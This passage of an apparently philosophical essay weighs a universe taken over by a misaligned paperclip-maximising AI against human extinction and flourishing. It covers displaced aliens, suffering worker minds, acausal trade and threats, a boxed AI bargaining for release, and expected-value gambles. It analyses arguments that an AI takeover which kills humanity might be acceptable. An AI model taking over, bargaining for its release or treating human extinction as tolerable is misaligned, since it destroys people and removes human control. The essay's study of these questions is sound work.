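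A critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz replied that we have only one example of a species that might colonise space. Humans have extended moral concern from their own tribes to strangers and, in part, to animals. They have also built factory farms, carried out genocides and shown an unusual amount of planned aggression for a primate. Aliens could easily be better or worse than humans. The critic added that any other civilisation would start late, since another species on Earth might need millions of years to develop and aliens might need billions. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying more galaxies out of reach, so latecomers would do less good or harm than an AI that left Earth this century.

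If the maximiser reached aliens who were already alive, it would kill them as well as take their space, because it would have the same reason to use their atoms as it had to use ours. Someone like Narveson, who sees nothing bad in future people never existing, could object strongly to this killing while being untroubled by alien civilisations that never get started.

### Workers that suffer

A maximiser has to mine planets, build factories and repair its machines, so it might create other minds to do the work. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that an AI like this could cause suffering on an enormous scale without intending to.

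They argue from the example of animals that an AI designing worker robots, or software agents with no bodies, might give them something like pain if this made them work better. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded that we should consider at least all vertebrates capable of pain. Pain keeps an animal away from what would injure it, and the fact that pain evolved suggests that it might be the simplest way to do this.

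Empathy sometimes stops humans from causing pain, and it evolved among creatures that had to live with one another. An AI with no equals would not have to live with others like itself, so it might never develop empathy. It would then have reason to build the most efficient workers it could, regardless of how they felt. Sotala and Gloor conclude that there could be far more suffering than in an advanced human civilisation, where at least some people would want to prevent it.

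The weakest step is from a useful pain signal to a painful experience. The signal might work without anybody feeling it, as may be the case with "functional" pain in today's AI models. Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that much depends on which processes can suffer. If very simple algorithms can, an AI that never thinks about suffering could run huge numbers of them by accident. If suffering requires something specific, such as the kind of self-model that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger describes, there might be few sufferers or none.

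Even if the workers were conscious, it isn't clear that their lives would be bad on balance. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that evolution may have made pain stronger than pleasure. An animal that never stopped enjoying its food would never stop eating, so pleasure has to fade, whereas lasting pain is less dangerous. Evolution wouldn't have shaped designed minds in this way, and nobody knows how they would feel by default. They also thought that a little concern for such workers could prevent most of their suffering without reducing productivity much. That is reassuring about a civilisation with some concern for its workers, but the maximiser has none and wouldn't give up even one paperclip to make them comfortable.

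The total would also depend on how many workers the maximiser needed and for how long. Suppose a flourishing civilisation uses 10% of its matter to run happy minds, and this is worth 100. If the maximiser used 1% of the same matter for equally intense suffering over the same period, the suffering would count for −10. If it used a millionth of the matter, the suffering would count for −0.001. The maximiser has a reason to keep the share small, because it could turn the metal in its workers into paperclips, and it can scrap the workers once the other paperclips are made. But someone who thinks suffering matters five times as much as happiness would multiply either figure by five, and someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering couldn't use this scale.

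The critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who gives suffering special weight, tentatively expected unaligned AIs to cause slightly less suffering than humans would by colonising space. People might take wild animals to other planets or simulate them, and many wild animals die painfully soon after birth. So someone can worry that the maximiser's workers would suffer without thinking that its universe would contain more suffering than a human one. Extinction would avoid the suffering in both universes, though aliens might cause suffering of their own.

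Someone who co-wrote the 2017 paper said in the 2018 discussion of Christiano's post that they would be happy with an unaligned AI as long as it didn't add a great deal of suffering to the universe. This person could also be content with a paperclip universe, but for a very different reason from the commenter who liked the permanent mark.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* separates suffering that is a side effect of a large project from suffering that somebody inflicts on purpose. (An "s-risk" is a risk of suffering on a cosmic scale.) The workers' pain would be a side effect. A maximiser has no interest in cruelty for its own sake, but it might find it useful as a threat.

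### Trading with civilisations it never meets

The universe may be so large that it contains many civilisations too far apart ever to exchange signals. Some people think two of them could still make a deal, which they call acausal trade because neither side's action affects the other's.

An easier case is a game in which you and your exact copy sit in separate rooms, and each of you can either give up a little to help the other or do nothing. Your choice can't affect the copy, but the copy reasons exactly as you do, so if you decide to help, you can be confident that it has decided to help too. Acausal trade extends this to strangers who can predict each other. The maximiser works out that there is probably a distant civilisation that cares about happy lives wherever they are, and that civilisation works out that paperclip maximisers probably exist. Each helps the other if it predicts that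 the other will help in return.

This is worth doing only if each side can give the other more than it gives up. Suppose a unit of resources near the maximiser can make either 1 unit of paperclips or 3 units of happy life, while near the distant civilisation it can make either 3 units of paperclips or 1 of happy life. If each side spends 10 units of resources on the other's goal, the maximiser gives up 10 units of paperclips and gets 30, and the civilisation gives up 10 units of happy life and gets 30. The paperclip universe now contains some happy people, and there are 20 more units of happy life in total. If a unit of resources had made the same amount of either thing in both places, neither side would have gained.

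Many decision theorists would reject this reasoning. According to causal decision theory, you should choose the action with the best effects, and nothing the maximiser does here can cause anyone to make paperclips there. A maximiser that followed this theory would keep all its resources for its own paperclips. Acausal trade requires an agent to consider what its choice implies about the choices of those who predict it, and we don't know whether a real AI would reason like that.

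The predictions are difficult too. A paperclip maximiser locked in a box might offer you half the universe if you let it out. It has a reason to keep the promise only if your decision depended on whether it would. If you only looked at its code and guessed, it can see later that you would have released it anyway, so it gains nothing by keeping the promise. Prediction is harder still for distant civilisations, which can't look at each other's code.

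Participants in the 2018 thread discussed a similar problem with a scheme that Christiano himself called "completely insane". In it, a civilisation afraid of building a bad AI could simulate aliens and hand its world over to them, provided they were the kind of people who would do the same for others. If every civilisation did this, they would all exchange worlds. One participant objected that a perfect simulation has to be smaller than the civilisation running it, so two civilisations of equal size can't both fully simulate each other and would have to guess. Christiano thought they could guess well by testing the aliens' decisions under many different conditions.

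Even if trade works, it isn't necessarily good. In a 2024 online discussion about whether aligned AI would really lead to a better world than unaligned AI, one participant guessed that perhaps half the value of a universe under a misaligned AI would come from acausal trade. Another thought that trade could make such a universe worse, partly because of threats. A maximiser doesn't care about suffering, so it could threaten to create suffering minds unless a compassionate civilisation far away made paperclips. Each side might also rush to commit itself before working out what the other would do, like two drivers heading for each other who both throw away their steering wheels.

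The hopeful respondent replied that carrying out a threat wastes resources, and that an agent can avoid the rush by promising to act later as if it had always made the wisest commitments. They doubted that threats would capture more than 5% of the resources we care about, and guessed that the gains from trade might be worth around 10% of the value of our universe. They said they were "wildly uncertain" about both numbers.

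The sceptic also argued that if most of what a civilisation achieves comes through its influence on distant places, what it does at home hardly matters. A good civilisation from Earth would probably improve those places, while an unaligned AI might compete with good civilisations to manipulate weaker AIs there. This harm could outweigh anything the unaligned AI did for its trading partners. The respondent answered that a civilisation with little to offer should have little influence, unless others care unusually strongly about what happens in its region.

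Neither side had any observations to support its view. Still, we can't count trade only as a benefit of the paperclip universe, because the same ability to predict distant minds would make both bargains and threats possible. Predicting those minds could also add to the suffering within the paperclip universe, if the maximiser did it by running detailed simulations of them.

### Comparing the two futures

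A simple sum combines these effects. Let $q$ be the chance that somebody else eventually uses the space, and $A$ the value of what they make of it. (This $A$ is for aliens and other newcomers, and has nothing to do with the $A$ in the earlier discussion of extinction.) Let $m$ be the value of the AI itself, including any satisfaction it gets, $t$ the value of its trades, and $s$ the badness of the suffering it causes. If the deaths on Earth are equally bad either way,

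$$\text{Extinction} = q \times A, \qquad \text{Paperclips} = m + t - s .$$

Brauner and Grosse-Holz valued extinction in the same way and reduced the probability to allow for newcomers starting late. The table uses invented numbers on a scale where the empty universe is worth 0 and flourishing is worth 100.

| Case | $q$ | $A$ | Extinction | $m$ | $t$ | $s$ | Paperclips | Better future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
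| Aliens are common | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | Extinction |
| Aliens are rare | 0.05 | 40 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | Paperclips |
| Aliens are fairly rare | 0.15 | 40 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | Neither |
| Workers suffer badly | 0.05 | 40 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 15 | −8 | Extinction |
| Aliens do more harm than good | 0.5 | −20 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Paperclips |

The first three cases differ only in how likely it is that somebody else will use the space. As long as $A$ is positive, paperclips come out ahead when

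$$q < \frac{m+t-s}{A},$$

which with these numbers means when $q$ is below 0.15. Two people who agree completely about the value of the AI, its trades and its workers can therefore rank the futures in opposite orders because they disagree about astronomy.

Evidence about aliens may affect $q$ and $t$ differently. The value of $q$ depends on who could reach the galaxies the maximiser would take. The maximiser's trading partners could be anywhere, so if the universe is infinite, there may be many of them even if the nearest is extremely far away. Someone who thinks civilisations are extremely rare could therefore have a low $q$ without ruling out trade.

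A small chance of terrible suffering can also outweigh everything else. Suppose we keep $m = 2$ and $t = 5$, and think there is a 95% chance that the workers feel nothing and a 5% chance that their suffering counts for 200. The average value of $s$ is then

$$0.05 \times 200 = 10,$$

so the paperclip universe is worth −3 on average, although it would most likely be worth 7. A person could expect the paperclips to be better than nothing and still rather not take the chance.

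The respondent who was hopeful about trade thought a misaligned AI was probably somewhat worse than having no spacefaring civilisation from Earth, because aliens might use the space instead. But they thought it was considerably better than nobody ever making much use of the resources between and within the galaxies. The first alternative is close to what extinction means here, and the second is close to the empty universe. So this respondent could have agreed or disagreed with Christiano's 2018 claim that paperclips are better than extinction, depending on whether "extinction" meant that others could still use those resources.

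We can use some of their other guesses to estimate how likely they must think it is that aliens would use the space well. If the best future by their own values is worth 100, they put an AI's use of the universe at about 11, leaving trade aside. If trade provides half the total value, the total is about 22. Extinction is somewhat better than this only if $q \times A$ is a little over 22. With aliens worth 50, $q$ must be above 0.44, which is plausible if Hanson is right but rather high if intelligent life is as rare as Sandberg and colleagues think it could be. The respondent called these guesses "incredibly unconfident", so we shouldn't put much weight on the exact threshold.

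The sceptic's best guess was that a universe under a misaligned AI has negative expected value, partly because they gave some weight to moral views that focus on suffering. On that estimate, the AI's universe is worse than an empty one, and also worse than extinction unless aliens would then make things even worse. The respondent replied that suffering as a side effect is probably much less intense, per unit of computing power, than happiness created on purpose. That is a good reason to expect less suffering from the AI than happiness from a flourishing civilisation. It is a much weaker reason to think the AI's universe is better than nothing, because a maximiser doesn't create happiness on purpose either, except perhaps as part of a trade.

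Both were discussing misaligned AIs in general, some of which might have interests that we would partly share. About half of the respondent's 22 points come from what such an AI would do for its own reasons. A literal paperclip maximiser would earn few of those points, or none if it isn't conscious, so nearly all its value would have to come from trade. Another participant in the 2024 discussion expected an unaligned AI to fill the universe with some strange object of obsession, and thought that universe would probably contain few minds. If that AI doesn't trade either, its universe is worth about nothing. Extinction is then better if there is any chance that somebody else would use the space well and no comparable chance that they would use it badly.

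## How far apart the three futures are, and what that changes in a choice under risk

Christiano and the 2018 commenter both rank flourishing first, paperclips second and extinction last, but that ranking doesn't show whether a paperclip universe is almost as good as flourishing or barely better than extinction. Someone who could simply pick a future would pick flourishing either way. The difference matters when every option carries a risk, for example when a plan that makes paperclips less likely makes extinction more likely.

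### Measuring with gambles

Let extinction be worth 0, flourishing 1 and the paperclip universe $p$. Forethought defines amounts of value through gambles. It counts a wonderful future as more than twice as good as another if an even chance of the wonderful future or extinction is better than a guarantee of the other. We can find a person's $p$ in the same way, by offering them a choice between a guaranteed paperclip universe and a gamble between flourishing and extinction. Their $p$ is the chance of flourishing at which they rank the two options equally. Someone who would take the gamble at a 35% chance of flourishing, but not at 25%, has a $p$ of about 0.3.

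If a person thinks paperclips are worse than extinction, perhaps because of suffering workers or displaced aliens, $p$ is negative and we have to turn the offer round. They now choose between certain extinction and a gamble between flourishing and paperclips. If they rank these level when flourishing has a one-in-three chance, their $p$ is −0.5, because

$$\tfrac13 \times 1 + \tfrac23 \times (-0.5) = 0 .$$

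The zero on this scale is extinction, which leaves room for other minds, and not the empty universe. In the first set of made-up numbers, the empty universe and the paperclips were both worth 0, extinction 5 and flourishing 100. That gives

$$p = \frac{0-5}{100-5} \approx -0.05 ,$$

so a person who thinks paperclips are worth exactly nothing can have a slightly negative $p$.

Now suppose there is a probability $r$ that we get paperclips instead of flourishing. The expected value, meaning the average weighted by probability, is

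$$(1-r)\times 1 + r\,p = 1 - r(1-p).$$

An extinction risk of $e$ has an expected value of $1-e$, so the two risks are equally bad when

$$e = r(1-p).$$

We can get the same answer by swapping outcomes. A person whose $p$ is 0.5 values paperclips the same as a coin toss between flourishing and extinction, so they can substitute that coin toss for paperclips in any gamble. A 50% risk of paperclips then becomes a 25% risk of extinction.

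| Value of paperclips ($p$) | Extinction risk as bad as a 50% risk of paperclips |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 75% |

All four people in the table prefer flourishing to paperclips, and the first two also prefer paperclips to extinction. Yet the second should accept fifty times as much extinction risk as the first to remove the same danger. If $p$ falls below −1, the formula gives more than 100%, so certain extinction would be better than an even chance of paperclips or flourishing.

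### "Halfway" and "99% of the way"

Christiano called his disagreement with the commenter mostly quantitative. He wrote that if paperclips are halfway between extinction and flourishing, then getting them is "nearly as bad" as extinction and avoiding them is "nearly as important". But halfway means $p = 0.5$, which makes paperclips half as bad as extinction. A $p$ of 0.1 would fit "nearly as bad" better.

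Christiano's remark about importance is easier to defend, because how much effort a danger deserves depends on how likely it is and how much anyone can do about it, as well as how bad it is. If paperclips were half as bad as extinction and twice as likely, the expected loss would be the same. People's estimates of these risks differ by much more than a factor of two, so he may have meant that a factor of two wouldn't change what he worked on. It would still change the answer for anyone trading one risk directly against the other.

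The commenter replied that if paperclips are 99% of the way to flourishing, "whatever exactly that means", then they are pretty good. In terms of the gamble, it means a $p$ of 0.99, so a person with that value would take certain paperclips over a 98% chance of flourishing with a 2% chance of extinction. Probably few people would make that choice, and the commenter never said they would. The 99% was hypothetical, though it fits how highly they valued the maximiser's flourishing.

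The killing makes so high a figure harder to defend. In the earlier notation, extinction costs $D + L$, where $D$ is the badness of the deaths and $L$ the loss of humanity's future. If the deaths are the same in both futures and the paperclips add $A$, then

$$p = \frac{A}{D+L}.$$

Even if the paperclips made up for the whole lost future, so that $A = L$, they wouldn't bring anyone back. For $p$ to reach 0.99, the deaths must account for no more than 1% of the badness of extinction. That condition holds for a utilitarian who counts hundreds of trillions of future lives. But if the deaths are a third of the badness, $p$ can't be above two thirds. Someone with an equivalence view, who thinks only the dying is bad, has a $p$ of 0 unless the paperclips or the AI add value of their own. The commenter called the killing "very bad", so they would need to think the rest of the future matters enormously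 more. Christiano's question avoids this difficulty because it is only about the other stars and galaxies.

Even at a value of 0.99, paperclips are a small loss only compared with extinction. "Varieties of Doom", the essay that estimated the chance of AI successors having what matters, uses Bostrom's lower bound of $10^{34}$ years of human life that the resources of space could support. If value is proportional to years of life, losing one per cent of it is equivalent to losing $10^{32}$ years. The commenter could therefore value paperclips at 99% and still consistently regard them as a much greater loss than any war in history.

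### What a good successor has to be worth

To count as a good successor under Christiano's definition, an AI has to be better than a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If aligned AI leads to flourishing, the gamble is worth 0.9 on the same scale, so a good successor has to be worth more than 0.9. A paperclip maximiser qualifies if $p$ is 0.99 but falls far short if $p$ is 0.5.

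The minimum drops if people would waste much of what an aligned AI gave them. Suppose they would achieve, on average, 60% of the value of a flourishing future. The gamble is then worth $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$, and many more successors would pass the test. Barnett's doubts about how much good aligned humans would do by total utilitarian standards therefore make the test easier to pass.

Passing the test doesn't make an AI the best choice either. Handing the world to a successor worth 0.95 is as bad as a 5% risk of extinction, so if people could build an aligned AI with only a 2% risk of extinction, they should do that instead. Christiano also preferred alignment because it lets people keep thinking before they decide anything irreversible.

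He also guessed how much an average unaligned AI might be worth. If forced to give a figure, he said, he would estimate that the value of what such AIs do on their own terms recovers 25% of the expected value we lose by building them. He was very uncertain, and thought that more reflection could bring the figure down to 0% or take it above 90%. If the loss would otherwise be total, a 50% risk of unaligned AI is as bad as the following extinction risks:

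| Share recovered | Equivalent extinction risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 25% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 5% |

An average of 0.25 could mean that every unaligned AI is worth about a quarter as much as flourishing, in which case none is a good successor. Or a quarter of them could be worth as much as flourishing and the rest nothing. If none has negative value, at most about 28% can be worth more than 0.9, since otherwise the average would exceed 0.25. Christiano thought some unaligned AIs probably were good successors and wanted people to find out which. That research would be worth much more if the values are very unequal, because choosing well could then secure nearly all the value of flourishing.

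Others put the average closer to zero. MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) groups misaligned AI takeover with human extinction as a future of roughly zero value. Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that such low estimates often come from a stereotype of unaligned AI, above all the paperclip maximiser. His evidence that the stereotype is influential is weak, since it was a Twitter poll he ran himself. But he was right that we can't infer much about the average from the value of a literal paperclip universe. A person can consistently give the maximiser 0 and the average unaligned AI 0.25 if they expect many unaligned AIs to pursue something better than paperclips.

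### Two buttons

"Varieties of Doom" contains a more detailed gamble, a choice between two buttons. The first, which stands for pausing AI for 30 years, has a 15% chance of causing a nuclear war that kills perhaps 95% of people and ends industrial civilisation for good, because the survivors lack easily accessible fossil fuels. After such a war, a small population lives on for tens of thousands of years and then dies out. The second button, which stands for going ahead with AI, has a 10% chance of killing everybody and leaving the universe to AI successors, whose future is worth 70% of what ours could have been.

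The essay's author would press the second button if the successors resembled us in the ways that matter, and the first if they were paperclip maximisers. We can check this with expected values, assuming all goes well if the disaster doesn't happen.

| Choice | Chance of disaster | Value of the disaster | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First button | 15% | Collapse: about 0 | 0.85 |
| Second button, with humanlike successors | 10% | 0.7 | 0.97 |
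| Second button, with paperclips | 10% | $p$ | $0.9 + 0.1p$ |

Collapse gets about 0 because, by the essay's calculation, a population of 580 million for a million years would add up to $5.8 \times 10^{14}$ years of life, which is almost nothing beside $10^{34}$.

With humanlike successors, the second button is clearly better. With paperclips, the first is better only if

$$0.9 + 0.1p < 0.85, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < -0.5 .$$

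So the second button is better even if the paperclips are worthless. If $p$ is 0, it is still better by 0.05, because it carries a 10% chance of losing everything instead of 15%. The essay says that a one-in-three chance of getting successors we would value is high enough to keep pressing the second button, but by this calculation even a zero chance would be enough.

Setting $p$ below −0.5 is an extreme view, since anyone who does so should choose certain extinction over a gamble with a one-in-three chance of flourishing and a two-in-three chance of paperclips. Many people who are disgusted by the maximiser, the essay's "soulless monstrosity", might still take that gamble.

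One way to get below −0.5 is to worry about a small chance of something much worse. If there is a 6% chance that the maximiser's universe contains suffering ten times as bad as flourishing is good, and it is otherwise worth 0, then $p$ is −0.6. The author could also value the collapse more highly. Let $c$ be its value. The first button is then better than the second with paperclips if

$$0.85 + 0.15c > 0.9 + 0.1p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad 3c - 2p > 1 .$$

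If the paperclips are worth 0, $c$ has to be above one third. The second button with humanlike successors remains better until $c$ reaches 0.8, so any value of $c$ between one third and 0.8 gives the author's choices.

Somebody might value the collapse in that range because they doubt it would be permanent. A 40% chance of recovering and then flourishing would be enough. They might also think that tens of thousands of years of ordinary human life are worth a good part of a galactic civilisation. The essay leans slightly this way when it says we aren't pure utilitarians and warns against being swayed by a tiny fraction of an enormous future. But its case for the second button also calls the difference in expected value "literally astronomical", which wouldn't be true if the collapse were worth half as much as flourishing.

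Concern for people alive now doesn't explain the switch. The first button has a 15% chance of killing 95% of people, or about 14% on average, whereas the second kills 10% on average. Someone who cares most about some humans surviving would prefer the first button, since the second might leave none. But they would prefer it whichever kind of AI took over, so this can't be why the author changes buttons.

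The result also depends on the gap between 15% and 10%. If the two disasters were equally likely, the first button would be better whenever collapse was even slightly better than paperclips. The author's strong reaction to paperclips would then be enough to favor that button.

### Soares's seven bins

In 2022 the AI researcher Nate Soares, working with Rob Bensinger, used a longer scale that sorts possible futures into seven bins:

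| Bin | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling our part of the universe with glorious, merely human civilisations |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
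| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

Soares gave tiny molecular squiggles, or "molecular paperclips", as an example of Unconscious Meh. That bin is ranked no worse than nothing, which matches Christiano's view, but the only distance specified between bins is the 95% cutoff at the top. Two people could sort every future the same way and still respond very differently to risk, because one thinks Pretty Good is worth half as much as Strong Utopia and the other thinks it is worth a millionth as much.

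One reader wouldn't toss a fair coin between Strong Dystopia and Strong Utopia but might accept the gamble if dystopia had only a 10% chance. If the alternative is an empty universe, refusing the coin toss means that, for this reader, the dystopia is worse than the utopia is good. Accepting the second gamble means it is at most nine times as bad as the utopia is good.

The neutral point in Soares's bins is an empty universe, so a future can be Unconscious Meh and still be worse than extinction if aliens would otherwise have used the space. Soares did expect an AI built with anything like current methods to do drastically worse than a random alien species. He wildly guessed that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. Suppose that aliens were certain to reach our galaxies, that two thirds of them still controlled their own future, and that these made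 the galaxies half as good as flourishing. If the rest produced nothing of value, extinction would be worth

$$\tfrac23 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac13$$

on a scale where an empty universe is worth 0 and flourishing 1. Moving the zero to extinction makes worthless paperclips worth −0.5, which is just where the choice between the two buttons changes. But Soares also expected the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light-years away, so a lot of the space would stay unused for a long time and extinction would be worth less than this.

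### What contentment costs

People who find an outcome good enough make very different choices depending on whether they still care how far it falls short of a better one.

Take someone who values paperclips at 0.6 and is content with anything above 0.5. They face a 50% risk of paperclips instead of flourishing, and they could remove it by accepting a 1% risk of extinction. If they go by expected value, this is an excellent deal, because leaving the danger alone is worth 0.8 and removing it is worth 0.99. They should accept an extinction risk of up to

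$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.2 ,$$

or 20%. But if they only want the best chance of an outcome that is good enough, they should refuse. They are already certain to get one, and the deal would cut the chance to 99%.

If they raise their threshold to 0.8, paperclips become as unacceptable as extinction. They should then accept any extinction risk below 50% to remove the same danger, including 40%, which is twice what the expected values justify. Under a rule based only on the threshold, the loss from paperclips is either zero or as large as the loss from extinction, and moving the threshold can switch it from one to the other even when the person's opinion of paperclips hasn't changed.

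Bostrom once recommended a rule of this form, "Maxipok", under which people who want to do impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He didn't think all OK outcomes were equally good. He considered the idea of existential risk most useful if the likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between.

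*Beyond Existential Risk* shows how the rule can go wrong when there are intermediate outcomes. In its example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also make civilisation less diverse and more authoritarian, reducing its value at all future times by 5%. Maxipok favours the world government. But the expected value is 0.95 with it and 0.99 without it, because a guaranteed 5% loss of value is as bad as a 5% risk of extinction.

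Someone who is content with paperclips but prefers flourishing should also be willing to sacrifice something to avoid paperclips, in proportion to $1 - p$. Suppose they would delay AI by ten years to remove a 10% risk of extinction, and each year of delay is equally bad. If $p$ is 0.6, they should be willing to delay it by four years to remove a 10% risk of paperclips. If $p$ is 0.99, they should still accept a delay of about five weeks. Only someone who is indifferent between paperclips and flourishing, with a $p$ of 1, should accept no delay.

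This is why the commenter's distinction between being happy with two outcomes and having no preference between them matters in practice. But a content person who stops at "good enough" will also give up nothing for the better outcome, so their choices look the same as an indifferent person's. If the commenter was content in that way, Christiano's alleged mistake would not have affected predictions of their choices.

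Following Hare, we can represent a preference gap between paperclips and extinction by a range of values for $p$, say from −0.2 to 0.3. Faced with a 50% risk of paperclips, someone with this gap should accept any extinction risk below 35% to remove it and refuse any above 60%. Between 35% and 60%, some values of $p$ favor accepting the risk and others favor refusing it. The gap therefore leaves some choices open, but the person can still prefer flourishing and make sacrifices for it.

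### Whether such numbers mean anything

The value of $p$ depends on whose values it represents. A reader who tried to assign probabilities to Soares's bins gave up partly because they didn't know whether to use their own values or humanity's. Bensinger told them to use their own. That is enough to explain one person's choices, but a government deciding how much risk to take on everyone's behalf would also need a way to combine the values of people who disagree.

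Gambles can also measure fear of risk instead of value. A cautious person might think that paperclips are only 30% as good as flourishing but still want a 60% chance of flourishing before giving up a guaranteed paperclip universe, so their $p$ would be 0.6. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to gamble with extinction would refuse to give up that guarantee even for a 99.99% chance of flourishing. Their $p$ would be close to 1 even if they found the paperclip universe dreadful. Forethought accepts that some reasonable moral views don't allow quantitative comparisons at all.

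It is also hard to decide what to put at the top of the scale. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, free, peaceful and wonderfully happy. Most of us would probably call that flourishing. Giving it up for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction seems absurd. But if value keeps growing in proportion to the number of happy lives, a civilisation spread over billions of galaxies could be so much better that the gamble is worth taking.

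In one example, Forethought supposes that on such a view the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future. If paperclips are halfway between extinction and the common-sense utopia, their $p$ is 0.5 when that utopia is the top of the scale and 0.00005 when the best feasible future is the top. A 50% risk of paperclips is then as bad as a 25% risk of extinction in the first case and as an almost 50% risk in the second. The person's opinion of paperclips is the same in both cases, but in the second either disaster means losing a much better future, so the difference between the disasters is tiny by comparison.

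People who are unsure which moral theory is right have a further problem. Suppose someone is 90% confident in a theory that gives paperclips 0.2 and 10% confident in one that gives them −2 because of the suffering. Simply averaging the two gives

$$0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times (-2) = -0.02 ,$$

which puts paperclips just below extinction. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and flourishing is equally large on both theories. If the gap is only half as large on the second theory, that theory should have half the influence, and the average rises to about 0.08. Paperclips are now better than extinction, although neither theory has changed its ranking and the person is as confident in each as before.

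Forethought calls this choice of a common scale arbitrary, and gives a reason not to base it on the best physically possible future. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than people had thought. On a theory without an upper limit to value, this made the best possible future vastly better. If every theory's best future must count equally, someone learning this should have cut that theory's weight to less than a billionth of its former level in decisions about outcomes of a known size. It would be strange for a theory on which size matters so much to lose its influence because the universe turned out to be big. Other ways of matching the scales avoid this, but they give different answers about which gambles are worth taking.

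Many choices don't require an exact value of $p$, however. If the AI makes paperclips and the collapse has a value of zero, a person choosing between the two buttons only needs to know whether $p$ is above −0.5. Someone who can say only that $p$ is between −0.2 and 0.3 should press the second button.
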